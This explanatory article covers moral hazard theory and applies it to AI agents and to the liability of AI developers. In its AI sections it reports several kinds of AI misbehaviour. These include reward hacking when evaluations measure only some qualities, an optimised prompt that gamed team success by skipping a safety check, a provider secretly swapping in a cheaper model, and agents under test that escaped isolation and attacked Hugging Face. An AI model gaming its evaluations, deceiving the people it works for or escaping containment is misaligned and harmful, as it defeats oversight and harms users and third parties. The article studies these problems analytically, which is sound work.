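# Moral hazard in AI agents and in AI developers' incentives

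## What economists mean by moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency of a person or firm to take less care when others cannot see what they do, or when others bear part of the loss. "Care" means any precaution that takes money, time or effort and lowers the chance or size of a harm. The usual example is a householder who buys fire insurance and then takes less care with the stove. The term comes from insurance. Economists adopted it in the 1960s, developed a mathematical theory of it in the 1970s, and now apply it to employment, banking, medicine and accident law. Researchers also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work without close supervision and to the companies that build them.

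### From fire insurance to economic theory

The nineteenth-century fire insurers who coined the phrase used it more literally than economists do. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) says they used it for a mix of bad character and temptation, and applied it to people as well as situations. An insurer would turn away customers it considered "moral hazards".

Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard into the economics of medicine in 1963. Risk-averse people gain from fairly priced insurance, so he wanted to know why American patients could not insure against many medical costs. Part of his answer was that insurance works best when the customer has no control over the insured event. Patients have some control over medical spending, because they and their doctors choose how much care to use. Homeowners also have some control over fires, since carelessness makes a fire more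 likely and some owners commit arson. Latsis and Repapis's history of the concept, *From neoclassical theory to mainstream modelling*, points out that Arrow supplied formal proofs about ideal insurance but left moral hazard as an informal observation.

Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a short comment that removed the moral judgment. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* reproduces the passage in which he wrote that using more care when insured is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". In the extract reprinted in *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), Pauly reasoned that a patient with full cover uses medical care as though its price were zero. The patient may know that heavy use raises premiums, but restraint would save him almost nothing because the cost of his treatment is spread over all the policyholders. They would all be better off if they all held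 back, but none of them has a reason to. Pauly concluded that full insurance can be worse than partial insurance, and that some medical expenses should stay uninsured even if everyone dislikes risk. In a reply printed directly after the comment, Arrow agreed that complete insurance is no longer the ideal once cover affects demand.

Baker objects that economists exaggerate how much real insurance changes incentives and undervalue the protection it gives, and that politicians then use the theory to justify cutting help for the poor and the injured. There is still good evidence that insurance has some effect. The economist Amy Finkelstein, quoted in Econlib (2015), concludes that Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25 percent. But extra spending on treatment is not the same as carelessness about one's health, and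 a figure from medicine cannot be applied to factories or software companies. The theory gives only the direction of the effect, so economists have to measure its size in each field.

### Hidden action and hidden information

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984), published two decades after Arrow's first article, proposed plainer names, hidden action and hidden information, for the problems that economists had borrowed from insurers. In both, a principal delegates a task to an agent. Hidden action, which is moral hazard in its technical sense, means that the principal sees the result but not what the agent did. Luck also affects the result, so the principal cannot infer the agent's action from it. Hidden information means that the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. Insurers call their version of this adverse selection. For example, at a uniform premium, customers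 who know they are likely to die young buy more life insurance, and healthier customers buy less.

The difference matters for remedies. In adverse selection, customers need not change their behaviour, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. It may sort them by offering a cheaper policy with a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays). In moral hazard, the contract itself changes what people do. CORE Econ's textbook *Asymmetric information* also counts an action as hidden if the principal knows about it but could not prove it in court. It adds that moral hazard requires a conflict of interest, because an unseen agent who wants exactly what the principal wants poses no problem.

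### Paying for results when effort is unseen

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out what a contract should look like in these conditions. The agent takes an action a, which can be thought of as effort. Effort and chance together produce an outcome x, measured in money. The principal sees x but not a, and so can only promise a payment s(x) that depends on the outcome. The agent dislikes effort and also dislikes risk. The principal looks for the payment rule with the best expected return, subject to two constraints: the agent must expect to do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and he will choose whatever action suits him best under the rule. If the principal is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average, the best rule satisfies

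1/u'(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x|a)/f(x|a)

On the left, u' is the value to the agent of one more dollar. It shrinks as his pay rises, so its reciprocal grows. Anything that raises the right-hand side therefore raises his pay. On the right, f(x|a) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of outcome x when he takes action a, and f_a is the rate at which that probability changes as he works harder. The ratio f_a/f is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. λ comes from the constraint that the agent must be willing to take the job, and sets the general level of pay. μ comes from the constraint that he picks his own action, and sets how strongly pay depends on results.

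If μ were zero, the right-hand side would be constant, and so would the agent's pay. The agent would be fully insured against bad luck and would have no reason to exert himself. Holmstrom proved that μ is greater than zero, so the best contract always trades some insurance for incentive, leaving the agent with some risk he would rather not carry. In statistics, the ratio f_a/f measures how strongly a result indicates more or less effort, so bonuses and penalties depend on the strength of the evidence about the agent's action, and not necessarily on the result's value to the principal.

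His own example is a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. If the firm could see the repairman's effort, it would pay him a flat 0.25 and he would supply an effort of 1 (the units are arbitrary). When it cannot, the best payment rule gives him (x/2 + 1/4)², where x is the actual running time. He gets about 0.06 if the machine fails at once, 0.25 if it runs for the average time, and much more if it lasts. His effort still falls to 0.5. The weighted sum of the two parties' welfare drops from 0.75 to about 0.56, partly because he works less and partly because he now bears risk.

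Suppose the firm can observe which component broke as well as the running time. Holmstrom showed that an additional signal makes a better contract possible if and only if it is informative, meaning that it adds to what the outcome already reveals about the agent's action. If a part outside the repairman's control failed, a short running time is weaker evidence against him, and the firm should pay him more than if a part under his control had failed. A signal can be informative even if the agent's effort doesn't affect it. A flood has nothing to do with how hard a sharecropper worked, but a landlord who knows that a flood destroyed the harvest should not dock him for the loss.

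However noisy the signal is, the principal can benefit from it by making pay depend on it slightly. The risk this adds for a risk-averse agent is negligible compared with the gain in incentive. The result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and it does not establish how much any given signal is worth.

Real contracts are much simpler than this. Arrow admitted that the theory explains why sharecropping exists but is a poor guide to its terms, which custom tends to set. He also acknowledged that doctors' fees don't depend on whether the patient recovers, even though patients can hardly judge their doctors' effort. He attributed the gap between theory and practice to the cost of writing complicated contracts, to judgments that nobody could specify in advance, and to rewards other than money, such as reputation and professional ethics. Repeated dealings also help, because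 luck averages out over many rounds and a principal who keeps a running total of results can eventually detect persistent shirking. Later economists extended the model to agents with several tasks, where rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, and to teams in which nobody can tell the members' contributions apart.

### A case in which pay cannot be negative

A risk-neutral agent, meaning one who does not mind risk, could remove the moral hazard problem by paying the principal a fixed sum and keeping everything he produced, provided he could afford the sum even when things went badly. He would then bear the full cost of his own carelessness, as a tenant farmer does who pays a fixed rent. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) rule out this arrangement by assuming that payments to the agent can never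 fall below zero, so moral hazard remains in their model even though both sides are risk-neutral.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Taking care costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The principal sees only success or failure, so she offers a bonus for success and nothing for failure. Care raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.3, so the bonus must be at least 33.3 to cover his cost of 10. A careful agent collects that bonus nine times in ten, so his expected pay is 30, which leaves him 20 after the cost of care. The principal cannot recover this 20 because she cannot fine him for failure.

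If success is worth 150 to her, she pays for care, because her expected return is 135 less 30, or 105, against 90 if she pays nothing and accepts a careless agent. If success is worth 90, she does not pay for care, because her expected return is 81 less 30, or 51, with it and 54 without it. She forgoes it even though care would create 27 in expected value for a cost of 10. Whenever success is worth between 33.3 and 100, care would create more value than it costs, but she does not pay for it.

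Now suppose the principal has an inspection that detects a careless agent half the time and never flags a careful one. She pays the bonus only for a success with a clean inspection. A careful agent collects it with probability 0.9, but a careless one collects it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. A bonus of 16.7 is then enough to make care worthwhile, and expected pay falls to 15. If success is worth 90, the principal nets 66 from a careful agent, and she would pay up to 12 for the inspection.

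### Losses larger than the injurer can pay

Arrow applies the same scheme to accidents, treating the person who causes an accident as the agent and the victim as the principal, though he concedes that this is an odd use of language. A court that orders the injurer to pay for the harm is in effect setting the payment rule. If the harm is larger than everything the injurer owns, however, the injurer cannot pay for all of it.

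*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of precaution plus the expected harm, but a risk-neutral injurer minimises the cost of precaution plus his own expected payment, which is capped by his assets. Shavell found that under strict liability, where injurers must pay for harm even if they were careful, those with very few assets take no care, and that above this level care rises with assets.

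A precaution that costs $0.5 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces expected harm by $1 billion, twice its cost. But a firm with only $20 billion to lose gains just $0.2 billion from the same precaution, so it declines. The firm would need $50 billion at stake to break even.

The firm in this example would refuse the precaution even if the victims knew exactly what it was refusing. Visible care does help under a negligence rule, because an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Taking the precaution then frees the firm from its entire expected payment, which is 2 percent of its assets, so $25 billion in assets would be enough to make the firm take it, but the firm with $20 billion still declines. Shavell also stresses that judgment-proof firms under strict liability enter dangerous lines of business too readily. In his example, an electric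 utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than those assets.

Insurance can fix this or make it worse. Suppose the law requires the firm to insure fully for the $100 billion. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, a fair premium is $2 billion without it and $1 billion with it. The firm then takes the precaution, because spending $0.5 billion saves it $1 billion, even though its own assets have not changed. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, so the precaution saves the firm nothing and the firm does not take it. The insurer expects this and charges $2 billion. The firm may even become less careful than it was without insurance. If the precaution cost only $0.1 billion, the uninsured firm would take it to protect its own $20 billion,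 but the fully insured firm would not if its insurer could not check.

A risk-neutral firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because the premium would be at least $1 billion and the firm expects to pay only $0.4 billion if uninsured. Most of the premium would cover losses that the firm would otherwise leave to the victims. This is the case for making insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) returned to it in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and again concluded that the requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead keeps out some firms that could have covered the expected harm of their activity, though not the worst case. Competition among insurers does not solve the problem of unobserved care either. Arnott and Stiglitz show that, outside certain limiting cases,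 a competitive market with moral hazard does worse than would be possible even with the insurers' limited information.

### The two cases in AI

An AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, can be in the same position as the repairman. Its user sees a finished report or a working program but often cannot tell how much checking went into it. Dütting and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that produces marketing material for a brand. They suggest basing payment on profit or audience engagement, whereas providers now mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed. However, the money would go to the provider, and the software has no wealth of its own. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in an AI agent's training affects its behavior the way pay affects the repairman's.

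The developer, the company that trains and supplies the AI model, is like Shavell's utility if its systems could cause more harm than it could pay for. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies the judgment-proof model to the leading developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), together with charity hazard, the reduced care that comes from expecting a government rescue. Here the developer takes less care because part of the loss would fall on somebody else, even though its conduct may be in plain view.

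## Models and experiments on AI agents whose actions go unseen

Researchers apply the theory of hidden action to software by treating the designer or user as the principal, the AI agent as the economist's agent, and the reward as the contract. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, the designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the comparison to systems in which one AI agent supervises others. The supervisor receives a finished result but does not see everything its subordinates read or all of their reasoning. No one can reliably work out what a model is doing from its numerical parameters, either.

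### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Moral hazard also requires a conflict of interest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) attributes this conflict to the gap between what designers want and what they manage to write down. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts fall far short of that. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

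Contracts have gaps because nobody thinks of every contingency, drafting is expensive, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties often plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each reason to one in AI design, where designers overlook situations, save on engineering, want things that no known method can teach, or expect to revise the reward later. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

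Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an assistant told to send a document by overnight mail. The law lets him choose the courier because his authority covers whatever he could reasonably understand the job to require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. But human agents also face financial and criminal penalties if they fail to meet the law's expectations, and Riedl and Desai point out that those penalties do not apply to software.

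### How much of the theory carries over

The main objection to the comparison is that contract theory takes the agent's preferences as given, while training shapes them. An employer can pay a worker for effort but cannot make him enjoy it, whereas a developer works directly on whatever plays the part of preferences in an AI agent. Several parts of the standard model then have no obvious counterpart. An AI agent does not have to be better off than it would be elsewhere before it takes the job, and it has no evident dislike of risk. Holmstrom's 1979 result that incentives are costly depends on the worker's dislike of risk, so it does not transfer as it stands.

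Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves. They accept that designer and AI agent share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. They reply that the designer sets it through a stated reward, and that the two sides are at odds once this reward differs from what people value. They call an AI agent "weakly strategic" if it only scores well on its own reward at people's expense, as the boat did, and "strongly strategic" if it would rewrite its reward or manipulate humans. Ordinary moral hazard requires only a weakly strategic agent. Their reply assumes that training produces a system that pursues the stated reward, but training could also produce tendencies that match neither the reward nor the designer's wishes.

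A separate dispute concerns AI systems much more capable than people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which such systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want and gradually gain influence at human expense. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an ordinary agency problem, and that the large literature on such problems gives no reason to expect losses on that scale. Economists measure part of the loss by the agency rent, which is what the agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the job done (the 20 that the careful agent kept in the earlier bonus example). Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, and that the serious harm comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated, a stage that a model of a single contract does not cover.

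The literature on agency theory is weak evidence for either side. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out an AI agent that finds a harmful method nobody foresaw. Few of them have an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that a court can enforce the contract. Small changes in the assumptions also change their results a good deal. Human principals overlook things too, so a principal's ignorance does not by itself make agency theory useless. But estimating the size of the problem in AI requires models and experiments built for AI.

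### Rewarding only what can be measured

The multitask problem is the part of contract theory that transfers most easily to AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test results can expect more test preparation and less teaching of whatever the tests miss. The result holds even if the agent is not risk-averse.

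Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI agents. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the evaluation was for. They assume that a task has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI agent has a fixed budget of effort (in practice, computation), and that its behaviour responds to the evaluation. More effort always improves a quality, but by less and less. The AI agent then divides its effort as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

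measured quality: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much the principal values the quality, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, where λ is between 0 and 1. The principal's real aims, so far as training has instilled them, drive the remaining 1 − λ.

For example, suppose a principal values a computer program's speed and security equally, with w = 1 for each, but the evaluation measures only speed, with r = 1, and λ is one half. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the AI agent has 100 units of effort. An even split would maximize true value, which is the sum of the two qualities. But speed has an effective weight of 1 and security only 0.5, so the AI agent spends 80 units on speed and 20 on security. Compared with an even split, this raises the measured score from 7.1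 to 8.9 and lowers true value from 14.1 to 13.4. A principal who looked only at the score would see a 26 percent improvement, although the program had become 5 percent worse. If λ were 0.9, the split would be about 99 to 1 and true value would fall to 10.9.

Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the AI agent always puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and the principal loses value. They call this result inevitable, but it depends on those assumptions. The distortion disappears if training instils the principal's aims completely, or if the evaluation covers every quality and weights each correctly. It shrinks if effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They also assume that total effort is fixed, so the evaluation can only misdirect effort, not increase it. In the example, cutting r towards zero would bring the division of effort back towards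 50/50, and the principal would do best with almost no reward. This is poor advice for a developer, who needs some kind of feedback to instil the right aims.

Their second proposition assumes that each pair of tools an AI agent can combine adds at least one new thing that can go wrong, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. They prove this, but their further claim that the distortion therefore keeps getting worse relies on a link between coverage and distortion that they never establish. Their own formula supplies a counterexample. With a hundred equally valued qualities, one of them measured, and everything else as before, the principal loses only half a percent of true value, because the AI agent treats the other ninety-nine alike. Low coverage becomes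 dangerous when the few measured qualities are rewarded heavily. If the reward on that one measure grew to equal the value of all hundred qualities together, the loss would be about 80 percent.

Wang and Huang offer only an intuition for another claim, that wider evaluation and better-instilled aims each make the other more useful. They also conjecture that above some level of capability an AI agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the principal could then be worse off with a more capable agent. They report no experiments.

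### An experiment with a costly check

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a different theory, Holmstrom's 1982 model of teams. In that model, several people produce a joint output and share the proceeds, but nobody can observe anyone else's effort. Suppose a precaution costs one worker 60 and adds 100 to the output. If she and a colleague split the output equally, she would get back only 50, so she skips the precaution. The shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so they cannot give every member the full return on their own effort. Holmstrom showed that, in general, no way of dividing the output produces the efficient amount of effort. The team needs something else, such as monitoring, penalties or an owner who keeps what is left over.

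In Malenfant's game, each of two AI agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee, k, and giving up a question of its own worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. In one version, Malenfant scripted the tested model's partner so that the team always succeeded if the model checked and always failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Checking therefore earned the model α − k, while answering its own question earned 0.35, so a model that maximised its own payoff would check only when α was above 0.35 + k, or 0.45 at a fee of 0.10. Checking was worthwhile for the two agents together at every fee tested, since it produced 1 and never cost more than 0.75.

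Five models made 3,015 decisions each. Three of them switched from answering to checking close to the predicted boundary. Averaged over nine fees, the error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. However, Opus often paid for the check even when doing so lowered its own payoff. It did this in 14.8 percent of decisions just below the boundary, but in 46.3 percent of all such decisions, because it checked more often where the loss was larger. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9 percent of such decisions. Both models answered every comprehension question correctly, so neither had misread the payoffs. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that checking paid less and chose it anyway to keep the other AI agent from an unsafe choice.

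Malenfant also ran the whole game without a script, at a fee of 0.10 and with equal shares. In this version, the models had to make the check, pass on the warning and act on the warning they received.

| Model | Paid for the check when it lowered the model's own payoff (scripted partner) | Checked in the full game | Team success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% |
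| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 90.0% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 26.7% | 0% |

The most self-sacrificing model in the scripted version did worst in the full game, and one of the two that never sacrificed anything did best. This is partly because some models often broke the game's format rules, and partly because a check now helped only if the partner checked too. By Malenfant's calculation, a self-interested player gained from checking only if the partner was more than 90 percent likely to check, so a model could decline because it doubted its partner. Some models checked less in larger groups. Opus checked 90 percent of the time in pairs but 14.7 percent in groups of ten, where Sol still checked 96 percent of the time.

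Malenfant then improved the prompts automatically by having a model review its own attempts and their scores and rewrite its instructions. Team success for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its checking rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The option that looked best in the game was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts told the model to skip it and take the next best. Judging the prompts by team success alone would have given the false impression that the AI agents were now checking carefully. When Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option random, success with these prompts fell to 12.5 percent, and when he made the worst-looking option unsafe, it fell to zero. With its original prompt, Muse scored 89.1 and 100 percent in the same two conditions. A second method, which replayed each case with a different hidden answer and gave credit only for checks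 that improved the result, brought Muse to 100 percent on both checks and success in all three conditions.

The payoffs in these experiments were numbers in a prompt. Nobody paid the models or trained them on the payoffs, so the boundary results show how far a model will adopt a stated objective but are little evidence of what its training rewards. Stated incentives may also matter less in ordinary work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave two models 60 tasks of the kind people give personal assistants, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success (p = 0.62). With so few runs, Su could have missed a small effect. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

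### Teams in which nobody owns the result

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave AI agents no private payoffs and watched how they divided responsibility. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a project manager split it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

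With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single AI agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

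Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any AI agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. On the news task, they explained the gap consistently for only one model.

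This adjustment provides only suggestive evidence, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. Better evidence comes from changes that Srinivasan and colleagues made to the teams. Peer review did not reliably help, even when they told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could edit any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single-agent level with every model. All five were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

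Strictly speaking, this is not moral hazard, because the AI agents had a common goal and none of them saved anything by neglecting safety. They kept to their assignments, which is usually what a user wants, but no assignment included the safety of the finished program. The case is closer to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's incomplete contract, except that the gap is in the division of labour instead of the reward.

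### The provider as hidden actor

The company that runs an AI agent can also take hidden actions, and it has financial reasons to do so. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with the seller. The user never learns of the lower price. When providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), the price does not depend on quality. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) points out that a provider can then secretly send requests to a cheaper model, and that the customer cannot tell a bad answer from bad luck. The paper cites documented drops in service quality but does not show that any provider caused them on purpose. Paying only for successful answers may not solve the problem. In the paper's benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 costs about 3.4 times as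 much to run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeds only 1.2 times as often. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider collects one payment either way and earns more with the cheaper model. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then gets nothing whichever model it used. Velasevic and colleagues apply the principle of Holmstrom's 1979 contract and propose a payment that grows with the statistical evidence that the answers came from the better model. They prove that this payment deters the provider from substituting the cheaper model, no matter when the customer decides to stop.

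## Who pays under present law when AI causes harm

A contract like the one Velasevic and colleagues propose can protect a paying customer, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into has to rely on liability law. The ordinary rule, negligence, requires the victim to prove that the injurer was careless, while strict liability does not. Either rule encourages a developer to take care only to the extent that it expects to have to pay for the harm.

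### How much a developer could pay

If a court awards victims more than a company owns, the company goes bankrupt and the victims share what remains with its other creditors. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but they owe nothing further. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest in businesses they do not run. It also means investors keep the gains from a risky product and bear only part of its worst losses.

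Researchers disagree about whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout asked which of them could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can cover with commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups, such as Mistral and Cohere, probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify, because they might be able to raise the money if their investors did not panic.

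Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. It filed to go public in October 2026, and a listing would give it another way to raise cash. But a company's valuation depends on its expected profits, and the accident that creates the liability could also wipe those out. Investors could also refuse to buy new shares after a disaster. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that public shareholders would have almost no control over the company, so they would share its losses without being able to insist on more care.

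Trout had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but he changed his mind after asking whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against accidents. He thinks they would not, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. Research into catastrophic risks also costs a lot up front, and competitors can use the results, so each company does too little of it. Trout offers his question only as an appeal to intuition.

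The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *The limits of liability* (2024) that some AI risks could cause harm so great that no court could collect the damages, which leaves developers with too little reason to prevent it. This is compatible with Trout's result, because the $20 billion in Trout's test comes from the limits of the insurance market and is not an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. A company that could pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay $1 trillion.

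Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages, on top of the victim's actual loss, in "near miss" cases. These are smaller accidents that are linked to the same danger as the catastrophe and that the developer can pay for. For example, if a developer with $20 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The developer's expected payment is only $2 million a year, because it has only $20 billion. If the same carelessness also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, punitive damages of about $10 billion for that accident would add about $100 million a year to the developer's expected costs, which restores its reason to take care.

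If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be about $100 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Weil accepts that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The award in the example is a thousand times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

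Liability can at most reduce the risk of human extinction indirectly, because nobody would survive to claim damages. Trout reasons that if lesser catastrophes tend to have the same causes as extinction, precautions against those catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building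 AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If the courts agree, developers will have to consider the cost of lawsuits when they decide how securely to run internal tests.

OpenAI's control over the incident is unusually clear, because it built the models, ran the test and chose the safeguards, and no customer was involved. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". Most cases will be less clear. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that few precedents establish who must pay for what an AI agent does or how careful developers have to be, and that a model's behaviour depends on its user as well as its developer.

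Criminal law is hard to apply when an AI agent causes harm. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. She also reports Weil's warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody legally responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful about civil law, telling a Senate subcommittee in September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both apply (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Victims can sue a careless developer for negligence, but the evidence of carelessness is usually inside the company, where they can't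 see it.

### Shields, safe harbors and preemption

The best-known American liability shield is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Supporters argue that no service could check millions of posts, and that without protection many would delete anything controversial or shut down.

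The same argument is much weaker for text that a model writes. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and a developer whose model composes a new sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. The developer has a better claim to protection when a chatbot reproduces somebody else's web page. Section 230 is also of little use to a developer whose AI agent breaks into a computer, because the complaint would be about the agent's actions, not anything it published. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would repeal Section 230, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

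Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would create a safe harbor for developers of AI tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they disclose how their systems work. NBC News reports that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, and that Lummis's office says existing rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to "unbounded legal risk". The exchange has some merit, because a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can catch some of its mistakes. But once a developer had made the disclosure, it would not be liable for carelessness short of recklessness. Holmstrom's firm would be in a similar position if it obtained better information about its repairman and then paid him a flat wage.

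OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that has a similar structure but covers much larger harms. Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, reports that it would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The shield would apply if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a rule, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for seriously injuring ten people but nothing for seriously injuring a thousand. Developers' limited assets already weaken their incentive to guard against the largest losses, and this rule would weaken it further.

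Some safe harbors aim to encourage companies to report accidents, since a company that expects to be punished for reporting has a reason to keep quiet. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent, the task force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Relief from regulators' penalties would do less to weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm if victims could still sue.

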